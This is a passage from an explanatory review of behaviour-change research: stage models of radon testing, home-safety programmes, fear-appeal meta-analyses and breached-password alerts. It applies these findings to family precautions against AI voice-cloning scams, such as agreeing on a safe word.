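The psychologist Neil Weinstein developed the precaution adoption process model, and he and Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, tested it on radon. They set out its present form in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (1992). Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008), in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, describe seven stages and the influences that are likely to move people between them:

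1. **Unaware.** The person has never heard of radon. News coverage does most to move people on.
2. **Unengaged.** The person knows about radon but has never thought about testing their own home. In a 1986 survey of a high-risk region, half the respondents were at this stage, though all of them knew what radon was. News, personal experience and conversations with friends who are considering a test can all help.
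3. **Undecided.** The person is weighing it up. What matters now is how likely and serious they think the harm is, how well the precaution works, how difficult it looks and what other people do.
4. **Decided not to act.** This is a side branch that leads away from action. People here are often well informed, and they tend to dispute or ignore information that challenges their decision.
5. **Decided to act.** The person means to test but hasn't done so. They need time, money, detailed instructions, reminders or practical help.
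6. **Acting.** The person tests.
7. **Maintaining.** The person keeps the precaution up. A single radon test needs no maintenance, but a radon fan does, and so does a safe word.

People can pass through a stage in moments or slip back to an earlier one. The model covers deliberate steps, not habits that develop gradually, so it suits agreeing a safe word better than checking a chatbot's answers every day.

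Three questions are enough to find out where someone stands on a precaution: whether they have heard of it, whether they have taken it and, if not, which of four statements best describes their thinking (never thought about it, undecided, decided against, decided in favour). Household AI quizzes could easily include them. If the only question is "Do you have a safe word?", families that have never heard of the idea, have rejected it or plan to choose a word this weekend all score zero.

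Most other theories of health behaviour, including protection motivation theory, place each person on a single scale from unlikely to likely to act, and anything that moves a person up the scale is useful. Weinstein and Sandman claim that the obstacles change from stage to stage, so a message may help one person and do nothing for another. Surveys cannot show which view is right, because people at different points on a single scale would also differ in their beliefs. A better test is to try both the right and the wrong help for each stage on people at two stages, and compare the effects.

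### The Columbus experiment

Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, ran such a test in Columbus, Ohio. Between 64% and 75% of homes there exceeded the radon level at which the US government advises action, and the city had not had a major testing campaign for eight years. Interviewers spoke to 24,484 residents by phone to find homeowners aged 65 or under who had heard of radon but not tested for it. Participants received a six-minute video of basic facts. The researchers then kept only people who were undecided or had decided to test, because they doubted that a short message could persuade anyone who had decided against testing.

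They then assigned participants at random to one of four conditions:

- **Likelihood.** A five-minute video gave evidence that radon levels in Columbus were high, showed local houses with a problem and rebutted common myths.
- **Low effort.** A five-minute video explained how to choose, buy and use a kit, and recommended a type. With it came an order form for kits at $7 or $16.
- **Both.** Participants received the two videos joined together, and the order form.
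- **Neither.** Participants received a letter saying that the researchers did not need them to watch a second video.

Nine or ten weeks after the second questionnaire, interviewers asked the participants whether they had ordered a test. Before the treatment, 71% of the 1,897 people in the final sample had decided to test and 29% were undecided.

| Stage before treatment | Outcome | Neither | Likelihood | Low effort | Both |
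|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Decided to test, or ordered one | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided | Ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Decided to test | Ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

Among people who had already decided to test, practical help raised the share who ordered a radon test from 8.0% to 32.5%. With evidence about the local danger instead, 10.4% ordered one, a difference from 8.0% that could easily be chance. Giving people both led to hardly more orders than the help alone.

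Among undecided people, the likelihood video more than doubled the share who went on to decide in favour of testing, but it did not increase orders. Measuring only intentions would have made the video look successful. The low-effort package raised orders by 5 percentage points in this group and by 24.5 points among people who had already decided to test. The package's effect therefore depended on the person's stage (an interaction), and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

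The researchers had not expected the low-effort video to persuade undecided people to test, but it persuaded many of them, perhaps because testing seemed so simple and cheap. The video lowered participants' estimate of a kit's price from about $26 to about $17.

If people pass through stages, the chance of moving two stages should be the product of the chances of moving each one. Among people who got the low-effort package, 36.4% of the undecided moved forward, and 32.5% of those who had already decided to test ordered a test. The predicted share of undecided people ordering a test was therefore 11.8%, and the actual share was 10.1%. For those who got both videos, the prediction was 19.5% and the result was 18.7%. The prediction was less accurate for the group that got neither, at 1.5% against an actual 5.1%, but that gap is only about five people.

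Viewers also only partly accepted the likelihood video, which put the share of local homes with high radon at 73%. On average, they estimated their own chance at 54%. They raised their estimates for their neighbours more than for themselves, so the gap between the two grew from 4.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Household AI tools that open with statistics about other people's losses could likewise lead families to conclude mainly that their friends should be careful.

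The information people ask for is a poor guide to what will help them act. After the introductory video, 74% of those who had decided to test wanted to know more about local radon levels, and only 33% wanted to know more about testing.

The Columbus researchers say they have not proved that distinct stages exist, since a complicated enough formula might produce the same pattern. Their participants were unusually well educated (77% had a college degree) and had agreed to watch each video twice. The low-effort package combined instructions, a recommendation and an order form, so it is unclear which part had the effect. Even so, the practical finding is strong. A family that decides to choose a safe word after taking an AI quiz is at stage 5, and more facts about voice cloning will probably not lead it to choose one.

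Later radon studies have often gone back to measuring what people say they will do. ESRI's *Map redesign leads to 72% rise in people saying they would test* describes an online experiment with 1,700 Irish adults that compared 16 versions of a radon risk map. A redesign produced the increase in the title. The likelihood video in Columbus had also raised intentions steeply, so it is doubtful how many of the people who said they would test would have ordered a kit.

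In *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing*, Kim, Scheffer-Wentz and colleagues (2023) gave 104 adults in Grand Forks, North Dakota, either a smartphone app about radon or printed brochures with the same information, and used bar codes to track free test kits. App users learned slightly more and were more likely to order a kit (69% against 54%), but only 39% of those who ordered one sent it back to the laboratory, compared with 68% in the brochure group. Of everyone who started, 27% of the app group and 37% of the brochure group completed a test. The numbers are small, and the researchers' explanation, that brochures lying around the house served as reminders, is a guess.

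### What people do about a high result

Dowdall, Fenton and Rafferty (2016) point out in *The rate of radon remediation in Ireland 2011–2015* that testing has no health benefit unless people with high results get the radon removed. Most don't. In the largest follow-up, Health Canada's *Residential Radon Mitigation Actions Follow-Up Study*, only 29% of the 1,132 homeowners whose level had exceeded Canada's guideline of 200 Bq/m³ had done anything about it. Among the 53 whose level was above 1,000 Bq/m³, 43% had. Remediation rates in Ireland, Britain, Vermont and New York State range from 15% to 50%.

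When Health Canada asked people who had not acted why, 35% said their radon level was not particularly high, although all of them were above the guideline. Another 18% mentioned the cost, 8% had not found the time, and 8% lacked information or did not know what to do. Having children at home made no difference. Of those who did act, 55% did so within three months and only 10% took more than a year.

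Maier, Hayes and Munday (2023), in *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model*, followed people in south-eastern Ontario from before their radon test until up to two years after it. Of the 370 people they reached at follow-up, 176 (47.5%) had taken action. This share is probably too high, because 527 homes had tested above 100 Bq/m³, the World Health Organization's stricter guideline, and the researchers lost track of some of them. If nobody who dropped out acted, the true share is 33%.

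In Ontario, people became less worried about radon after a high reading. The share who thought that someone in the household was likely to fall ill from it dropped by 49 percentage points. The wording had changed from "if radon is in my home" to a plain statement, which may explain some of the drop. But the share who agreed that lowering the radon would reduce the chance of illness fell by 23 points, and that question had not changed. More people also called the repair too expensive. In the terms of protection motivation theory, both threat appraisal and coping appraisal fell, whereas a risk assessment is meant to raise them. There was no comparison group, so the change might have happened without the test result, but the pattern fits what the Canadian homeowners said about their levels.

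Some people who find high radon levels at home can't afford to fix the problem, and others put it off. Irvine and colleagues surveyed 2,390 Canadians who had tested their homes. Of those who read their result as high, 38% had removed the radon or booked the work, 31% intended to but had not found time, and 29% could not afford it. A professional job cost at least 2,500 Canadian dollars. The people who couldn't afford it were younger, had lower incomes and were more likely to have children at home. Those who put it off had the highest incomes and were mostly men. A subsidy would help people who can't afford the work, while those who put it off need a deadline or someone to make the booking.

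Irvine and colleagues also found evidence of false reassurance, and the trials of disease-risk scores had found little. Most participants had read their result as low or safe, and 72% of all participants remembered feeling relieved or confident. Yet 40% of those who thought their level was low or safe were receiving a yearly radiation dose above the threshold for a measurable increase in lung cancer risk. Among people who remembered a reading between 200 and 499 Bq/m³, 23.5% considered it low or safe. Part of the problem is that Canada's guideline is twice the World Health Organization's, and some people in Ontario with readings between the two took the higher figure as permission to do nothing.

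The best trial of free testing is *FRESH* (Hahn, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 515 homeowners in Kentucky. It gave half of them free kits for radon and tobacco smoke in person, followed by a telephone session about the results. Anyone with high radon also got a $600 voucher towards removing it. The control group could ask for free kits later. In the treatment group, 85% tested, against 37% of the control group, so handing people a kit gets many more of them to test than telling them they can have one.

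The voucher did much less. Of the 59 treatment homes with high radon, 10 (17%) had it removed, compared with 6 of 33 (18%) in the control group. This comparison is not quite fair, because the control homeowners had sought out a test and were probably more motivated. Among everyone who entered the trial, about 4% of the treatment group and 2% of the control group had radon removed, a difference of four households that could be due to chance. Average radon levels did not change in either group.

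The treated homeowners scored higher than the control group on a scale of readiness to remove radon after three and nine months, but the difference had gone by 15 months. Hahn and colleagues suggest a reminder at nine months. The scale is hard to interpret, however, because it merges people who are undecided, people who have decided to act and people who have decided not to. In Columbus, these groups either behaved very differently from each other or were left out by the researchers as hopeless. Weinstein and colleagues also warn against averaging stage numbers, since the stages are not equal steps.

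Lowering effort therefore worked for testing but not for removal, most likely because of how much effort remained. A free kit leaves a homeowner with almost nothing to do, whereas a homeowner offered $600 off removal must still find a contractor, arrange the work and pay the rest. *Co-Designing Communication* (2023) describes the same pattern across the field, with campaigns raising testing slightly and leaving removal mostly unchanged. Most AI precautions are more like testing than removal, since a safe word is free and a privacy setting takes a few minutes to change.

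Taking action does not always make people safer, either. Health Canada offered a second test to homeowners who said they had reduced their radon, and about 70% had lower levels. Sealing cracks in the floor or walls alone cut radon by 13% on average, while fan systems cut it by 65%. Work by certified professionals cut it by 88%, and homeowners' own work by 19%. Homeowners who only sealed cracks would count as having acted on a questionnaire, even though most of their radon typically remained.

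Protection can also wear off without anyone noticing. In *Follow-up study on indoor radon levels in Irish schools*, researchers retested rooms that had received a radon system after a national survey. Radon had risen back above the limit in 26% of the rooms and was more than double the limit in 10%. The likely causes were poor maintenance, a lack of repeat tests and the loss of knowledge when staff left. A family's safe word is similarly vulnerable if only one parent remembers it.

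### Home safety education for parents

Injuries are the leading cause of childhood death in industrialised countries, and most injuries to preschool children happen at home. Unlike radon campaigns, programmes to prevent these injuries usually have someone talk to parents face to face, and often provide safety equipment. The main evidence comes from *Home safety education and providing safety equipment for injury prevention*, a 2012 review by Denise Kendrick and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. It covers 98 studies with about 2.6 million participants, and 54 of the studies were similar enough to combine.

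Families that received these programmes took more precautions than families that did not. The last column of the table shows what each odds ratio would mean if half of the control families already took the precaution. (The starting figure of 50% is only an illustration.)

| Precaution | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Share of families, if 50% without the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Poison control number to hand | 3.30 (1.70 to 6.39) | 77% |
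| Covers on unused sockets | 2.69 (1.46 to 4.96) | 73% |
| Fire escape plan | 2.01 (1.45 to 2.77) | 67% |
| Working smoke alarm | 1.81 (1.30 to 2.52) | 64% |
| Fitted stair gates | 1.61 (1.19 to 2.17) | 62% |
| Cleaning products out of reach | 1.55 (1.22 to 1.96) | 61% |
| Medicines out of reach | 1.53 (1.27 to 1.84) | 60% |
| Safe hot tap water | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.86) | 59% |

These results are much better than those of most disease-risk scores. Nearly all the precautions are single jobs that a parent can finish in an afternoon. A fire escape plan is like a safe word, since a family agrees on both in advance for use in an emergency. The two largest effects are for the cheapest and simplest precautions, but their intervals are so wide that the ranking is uncertain.

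Programmes that gave families free or cheap equipment appeared to improve some precautions more than programmes that gave only advice. This matches the Columbus result, but the evidence is weaker because the reviewers compared different studies, and the programmes also differed in other ways.

The effect on children's injuries is less certain, and only a minority of the studies counted them. Overall, families in the programmes had 11% fewer injuries, with a confidence interval from 22% fewer to 1% more (incidence rate ratio 0.89, 0.78 to 1.01). Families in programmes that took place in their home had 25% fewer (0.75, 0.62 to 0.91). The reviewers found no good evidence of fewer burns, scalds or poisonings.

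Injuries fell by 22% in programmes that provided no equipment (0.78, 0.66 to 0.92), a larger drop than the overall average. Kendrick and colleagues attribute this unexpected result to two large studies that dominate the averages: one in clinics that gave out equipment without reducing injuries, and one in schools that gave out none and did reduce them. The result doesn't show that free stair gates are useless, because the setting, the children's ages or the teaching could explain the difference just as well as the equipment.

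The reviewers last searched for trials in May 2009, so their figures exclude later trials. A separate Cochrane review concluded that general parenting programmes also reduce injuries, particularly in higher-risk families, such as those of some teenage or single mothers. Kendrick and colleagues likewise found no consistent sign that home safety education worked less well for the children most at risk. That is encouraging, but these families had a person to teach them, which an online quiz does not provide.

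## Warnings designed to frighten

Home safety programmes sent parents a visitor and sometimes a free stair gate, but many public warnings about AI only alarm them. One such warning tells of a mother who hears her daughter crying on the phone and pays a ransom before learning that the voice was a clone. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether fear appeals like this spur people to act or make them look away. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American drug-prevention group, considers them ineffective.

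### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, explains how both sides could be right. It uses the two appraisals of protection motivation theory but puts them in order, so that people who meet a warning judge the threat first. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they ignore the rest of the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and then judge whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out.

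People who believe in the remedy try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or taking the recommended step. Those who see no workable remedy are still afraid, so they try to control the fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists ways they do this, including avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the risk.

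Suppose two grandfathers hear on the radio that nobody can tell a cloned voice from a real one any more. One also hears that a family can agree a safe word in a minute, and he rings his daughter that evening to agree one. The other, who hears only the warning, turns the radio off and decides that he would know his own grandson anywhere.

In Witte's model, more fear helps people who trust the remedy but makes others more defensive once the threat outweighs their confidence in it. If threat and efficacy simply added up, as in Rogers' 1985 experiment, more fear would always help a little. Witte's model also implies that one family may ignore a quiz result because it isn't worried, and another because it is too worried to think about it. More statistics might persuade the first family to act but would probably make the second more defensive.

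### How much fear appeals achieve on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest attempt to settle the argument, pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared a group shown a frightening message with a group shown a milder message, a neutral one or nothing. On average, the group shown the frightening message ended up closer to what the message recommended (d = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

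Tannenbaum's dissertation, also called *Appealing to Fear* (2015), gives the average as 0.27. Its main analysis assumes all the studies estimate one true effect, while the article allows the true effect to differ between studies. The article's assumption fits better because the results varied far more than chance would produce.

To turn an effect size into a number of people, researchers can use a conversion rule that Tannenbaum and colleagues applied in the other direction. The rule assumes that everyone has some inclination to act, that people act once it passes a threshold, and that inclinations follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve. One standard deviation on this curve is about 1.81 units of log odds (the logarithm of the odds), so a d of 0.27 gives:

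log odds ratio = 0.27 × 1.81 ≈ 0.49

odds ratio = e^0.49 ≈ 1.63

If 20% of families would agree on a safe word without any warning, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.63 gives 0.41, which corresponds to a share of 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or 29%. With the warning, nine more families in every hundred would agree on a safe word, and 71 would still have none. If only 5% would have agreed on one anyway, the same effect would raise the share to about 8%.

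This calculation assumes that the warning changes behaviour as much as it changes the index. The index combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and only 70 of the 248 samples measured behaviour. In the trials that Webb and Sheeran pooled, behaviour changed by little more than half as much as intentions. At that ratio, fear appeals with an average effect on intentions (d = 0.31) would change behaviour by about d = 0.17, and 25% of families would act instead of 29%.

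The direct evidence is better than that. In Tannenbaum's separate analyses, the average effect was 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. The interval for behaviour is wide (0.13 to 0.42) and corresponds to 24% to 35% of families acting. So the index does not obviously overstate the effect, but there are reasons to doubt that families at home would respond as strongly as these participants did. The studies that measured behaviour were mostly different from those that measured intentions, so their averages are weak evidence of how often people acted on their intentions. Researchers also often relied on participants' own reports of their behaviour.

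Other reviews also cast doubt on whether frightening messages change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles and finds that such messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and vaccine uptake was the same. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of road safety messages. The messages frightened people a great deal (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on how they drove.

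### Which warnings work better

The next table shows how the average varied with the message, the action and the audience. The last column applies the conversion rule, assuming 20% of families would have acted anyway. Its figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they treat the mixed index as a measure of behaviour.

| Type of study (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Samples | d (95% confidence interval) | Share acting, if 20% would anyway |
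|---|---|---|---|
| Message says the action works or is doable | 92 | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) | 35% |
| Message says neither | 154 | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) | 27% |
| One-time action | 82 | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 35% |
| Repeated action | 166 | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) | 27% |
| University students | 145 | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) | 32% |
| General population | 45 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.29) | 24% |

Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, as for repeated actions, such as exercising. If this pattern carries over to AI, a frightening message would be better at getting a family to agree on a safe word than at getting it to check a chatbot's advice every time. The comparison is between different studies, though, so something other than repetition may explain the difference.

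Women responded more than men, with d rising by about 0.03 for every 10 percentage points more women in the audience. If that trend is linear, d would be about 0.3 higher for an all-female audience than for an all-male one, a difference as large as the average effect. But the difference was no longer significant when Tannenbaum looked at behaviour alone, so it is weak grounds for sending mothers and fathers different warnings.

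The average participant was 23, and more than half the samples were made up of university students. In the general population samples, which resemble parents most closely, the effect was 0.14, and the lower end of its interval was zero. The intervals for students and the general population overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance, but a designer of AI warnings would be unwise to expect the effect found in students.

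More frightening messages did not work better. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest and middle levels of fear in 21 samples that had at least three levels, and found a difference close to zero (d = −0.05, −0.34 to 0.24). They conclude that going beyond a moderately frightening message neither helps nor harms, but the interval is wide enough to allow for a modest amount of either.

These comparisons are between different people, but Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point to newer studies that follow the same people as their fear rises and falls. In those studies, the relationship between fear and persuasion is curved, which is closer to the old idea that too much fear makes people turn away.

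Some of the average effect of 0.29 may come from information rather than fear. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred the one that got no message. People who read a frightening leaflet about tetanus also learn that a vaccine exists, so comparing them with people who read nothing can't separate the two effects. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples.

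### Does fear need a remedy?

Witte's model predicts that the effect of fear depends on how much people believe in the remedy. To test this, a researcher needs four groups, which get a strong or weak threat combined with strong or weak reasons to believe in the remedy. Comparing the first two groups in the example below shows what fear does when people see no way out, and comparing the last two shows what it does when they do:

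1. A mild message about voice cloning, without a remedy
2. A frightening message, without a remedy
3. A mild message, with instructions for a safe word and an explanation of why it works
4. A frightening message, with the same instructions and explanation

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). One of the three researchers explains on the blog Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews reached conflicting answers because they included studies that could not answer the question.

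The strict rules make each comparison more informative, but there are only six studies. A lack of effect at low efficacy might mean that fear does nothing there, or that the studies were too small to detect a modest effect. The result also implies that a remedy is of little use to people who do not feel threatened. A family that has never heard of voice cloning may see no reason to agree on a safe word, however simple it is.

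Tannenbaum and colleagues' database contains more pairs of samples that help test the prediction. The last two columns of the next table give the effect of a frightening message compared with a less frightening one or no message. I chose four pairs that fit Witte's model and two that do not.

| Recommended action and outcome | People in each comparison | No efficacy information, or discouraging information | Encouraging efficacy information |
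|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking (intention) | 277 and 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Seek help for bulimia (behaviour) | 22 and 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Use condoms against HIV (intention) | 30 and 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Protect oneself from HIV, Namibia (mixed index) | 124 and 124 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Get a tetanus vaccination (intention and behaviour) | 45 and 47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Exercise (intention) | 40 and 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

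In some of these studies, the low-efficacy message actively discouraged readers. The bulimia message warned that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult, and the condom message pointed out that infection was possible even with a condom. Many AI warnings discourage people by accident when they say that a cloned voice is impossible to tell from the real one. This may be true, but it undermines the one defence that most listeners think they have. Such a warning should immediately offer a defence that does not depend on recognising the voice, such as hanging up and calling back.

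The Namibian study, whose title begins "Scaring the Already Scared", suggests that frightening warnings do little for people who are already afraid. Even the message with efficacy information had almost no effect. If Bada and Nurse are right about public attitudes to cyber-attacks, AI warnings also reach people who are already afraid, and frightening them further would achieve little.

The tetanus and exercise studies are exceptions to this pattern. People may already have known that the tetanus vaccine works and how to get it, and so needed no reassurance. This would also explain why fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive average effect of 0.21. Without such a statement, people rely on what they already believe, which may be enough for them to act.

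### Telling people that it works or that they can do it

Tannenbaum and colleagues had counted a message as containing efficacy information if it addressed either response efficacy or self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín analysed the two separately and left out studies that measured only attitudes. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, they found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour combined.

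Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they gave evidence that the recommended action worked, compared with 0.18 when they did not address whether it worked. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). The researchers advise designers to always include evidence that the action works.

For a safe word, this would mean explaining that it protects a family because a scammer can copy a voice from an online video but not a word the family has never written down. Just adding "it's easy!" would help less.

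There are good reasons not to drop self-efficacy yet. Only one of the 84 manuscripts varied the two kinds of information independently, so the analysis mostly compares different studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, suggests that self-efficacy does matter. Programmes that raised only people's belief in the remedy had an extra effect of 0.38, while those that also raised their belief in their own ability had an extra effect of 0.98.

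The two findings can both be right if a sentence of encouragement rarely makes people more confident. Sheeran and colleagues looked at programmes that had raised confidence, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what the messages contained. The low-effort package in Columbus both described radon testing as easy and made it easier.

Bigsby and Albarracín also analysed the 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, in which researchers varied both fear and efficacy. Among people who saw the frightening message, those who also got encouraging efficacy information scored 0.79 higher on intentions and behaviour than those who got discouraging information or none. This is more than twice the average effect of fear appeals in the main analysis. It suggests that designers who already have a frightening message should work next on improving the advice.

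Most of this evidence concerns health. The effects in the 158 comparisons were largest for cancer (0.55) and for vaccines, disease and weight (0.52), and much smaller for driving (0.13), general safety (0.16, from only three comparisons) and the environment (0.06). Online scams are probably more like the topics with smaller effects. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no significant differences between topics, so the ranking may not be reliable.

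### What the two camps dispute

In 2018, Kok, Peters and three colleagues renewed the argument with an article subtitled "The false belief in fear appeals". At least seven commentaries followed. Anti-smoking campaigns were one of the main targets. As Malouff summarises the case in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), no convincing experiment shows that fear changes health behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, and smokers have little confidence that they can quit, so frightening them would be pointless at best.

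The two camps agree that fear appeals work better when people believe in the remedy, and their estimates for messages with high efficacy are similar (0.31 for Peters and colleagues, 0.43 for Tannenbaum and colleagues). When people lack that belief, Peters and colleagues expect threatening messages to have no effect or a harmful one, and want nobody to use them until a pilot study has shown that the programme raises efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues still expect a benefit, though a smaller one, and see little reason not to use them.

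Much of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from which studies they include. Tannenbaum and colleagues include any experiment that compared more fear with less and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This gives them 248 samples, but they have to infer the role of efficacy by comparing messages that mention it with messages that don't. Peters and colleagues include only experiments that can directly test the interaction between fear and efficacy, which leaves them with six.

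Peters and colleagues have the better design for testing whether fear and efficacy interact, and most of the pairs in the table support them. Their claim that fear without efficacy does nothing is less secure because it depends on so few studies. The disagreement hardly matters for an AI quiz, since a safe word is free and takes only a minute to explain, so there is no good reason for a frightening message to leave it out.

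### How long the effect lasts

Most of the studies were too short to show whether fear has a lasting effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing for 244 samples. In 194 of these, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message, and in only 27 did they wait more than two weeks.

The average effects in those 27 were no smaller than the same-day effects. For messages that mentioned death, d was 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks. For messages that did not, it was 0.34 on the same day and 0.46 later. However, these are different studies with different messages, and some of the results are hard to believe. One sample of 72 women had a d of 3.01, which raises the later average. A proper test would measure the same people several times, as in the smoking trials where an early benefit of genetic testing had disappeared by the last follow-up.

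Fear appeals do better with one-time actions, perhaps partly because the fear has to last only until the family has acted, although Tannenbaum and colleagues say that the cause is unknown. A parent who is frightened on Monday and agrees a safe word that evening no longer needs to be frightened on Friday. The family still has to remember the word, but fear is a poor way to help a ten-year-old do that.

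Repeating the message does not seem to help. Three studies in the database compared people who saw a frightening message once with people who saw it more often, and in all three the effect was weaker with repetition:

- In a study of attitudes by Horowitz (1969), d was 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several.
- In a study by Kirscht and Haefner (1973) that made general recommendations about diet and exercise, the effect on behaviour was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three.
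- In a study by Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) of women on a diet, people followed the advice less after the frightening version, with a d of −0.99 after one exposure and −1.23 after several.

Each comparison had between 27 and 60 people, so no single difference is reliable. Together they give a little support to the worry that people tire of alarms. A family that gets a new AI scare story every month from school, the bank and the news is in a similar position, and no study here shows that the later stories help.

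### Do fear appeals backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They divided the studies by message, action and audience, and on average the frightening message did not do significantly worse than the comparison in any group.

In roughly 70 of the 248 individual samples, the effect went in the wrong direction. Many of these reversals could be due to chance, since a study with 50 people will get a negative result about 15% of the time if the true effect is 0.29. But a few were large. Among 52 smokers, a frightening message that recommended a one-off health check had a d of −1.57. Among people committed to drink-driving, attitudes moved in the wrong direction by 1.07. In both groups, the message threatened a habit that people already had and may not have wanted to give up.

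Two studies of child safety in cars are closer to parents' situation. In one, with 1,425 participants, a frightening message without efficacy information had a slightly negative effect on the use of child safety devices (−0.10). In the other, a programme with 352 participants combined fear with efficacy information to promote booster seats, and had an effect of 0.54 on attitudes and behaviour. The studies differed in many other ways, but the contrast is in the direction Witte's model predicts.

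The best-known evidence that frightening people can do harm comes from Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenagers at risk of offending into prisons, where inmates told them in brutal terms what life there was like. In 2013, Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine randomised or quasi-randomised trials of such visits for Cochrane, with nearly 1,000 young people. Those who went were more likely to offend afterwards than those who did not, with an odds ratio of about 1.7. If 30% of the teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42% would have offended after one.

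None of these trials is among the 248 samples, so the two reviews do not directly contradict each other. The visits described a harm to motivate behaviour, so they count as fear appeals if the definition accepts "stay out of trouble" as a recommended action. But they gave the teenagers no specific step to take and little reason to believe they could change their lives. They also grouped young people at risk of offending together and exposed them to confrontation by adults whom some of them may have admired. Any of these could have caused the harm to the teenagers, with or without the fear.

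Scared Straight is good evidence that a frightening programme can look convincing to everyone involved and still do damage, which only a trial with a control group and a measure of later behaviour would reveal, but not that a leaflet about voice cloning will make families less careful. A school talk meant to shock pupils about deepfakes is more like the Scared Straight prison visits than a leaflet, and the school should give pupils something definite to do afterwards.

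## Leaked-password alerts and phishing tests

A leaked-password alert tells people about a harm that has already begun, because criminals have their password, whereas most fear appeals describe a harm that might happen. Employers also run phishing tests, which are harmless copies of the emails that scammers send to get people to click on a dangerous link or type in a password. An employee who clicks learns that a real scammer would have succeeded. In both cases, as in a household AI risk assessment, people get a result about themselves that they can act on. Phishing tests are also useful to researchers because the email system records every click, so they don't have to rely on self-reports.

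### An experiment with real leaks

Have I Been Pwned, a database of stolen logins run by the security expert Troy Hunt, covered more than 11 billion accounts in August 2022. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) used it to show American adults a leak that had affected them. Participants came from the paid-survey website Prolific and gave an email address for the researchers to look up. Those whose address appeared in a suitable password leak came back for the main survey, which showed them one such leak, picked at random, with the affected website's name and logo. Only 7% had already known that the leak affected them.

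Everyone also read a recommendation to change the password for that website. The researchers then added two kinds of text in every combination, a two-by-two factorial design:

- **Threat message.** Criminals may use the account to steal information or impersonate its owner, and may try the same password on other accounts, however long ago the leak happened.
- **Coping instructions.** Changing the password keeps criminals out and takes only a few minutes. A link to the website and a short list of steps followed.

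One group got the threat message, another the instructions, a third both and a fourth neither. The threat message corresponds to threat appraisal and the instructions to coping appraisal. Immediately afterwards, 1,386 people who had not yet changed the password said whether they intended to. Two weeks later, 1,175 of them reported what they had done.

| Text added to the alert | Intended to change the password | Said two weeks later that they had |
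|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Threat message | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Coping instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

The threat message alone raised intentions by 9 percentage points, and the two texts together raised the share of people who reported changing their password by 8 points (31.1% against 22.7%). Zou and colleagues call both effects small and conclude that such messages are useful but not enough. People who got both texts were 1.37 times as likely to report a change. The 1.54 that Zou and colleagues describe as "times more likely" is an odds ratio, which converts to a d of about 0.24, close to the average effect of fear appeals on behaviour.

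Even these small effects are uncertain. A test across all four groups found no significant difference in intentions (p = 0.11) or in reported changes (p = 0.15). The researchers had registered their comparisons with the control group in advance, but they made six without tightening the threshold for significance. The two significant results both had a p-value of 0.02 and would not remain significant after the usual correction. The three groups that got extra text did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether threat or coping information matters more.

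The coping instructions may not have worked. People who read them did not feel more able to change the password, or think it less trouble, than people who didn't. The threat message did make people feel more vulnerable and more confident that a new password would help.

### Why so few people changed their passwords

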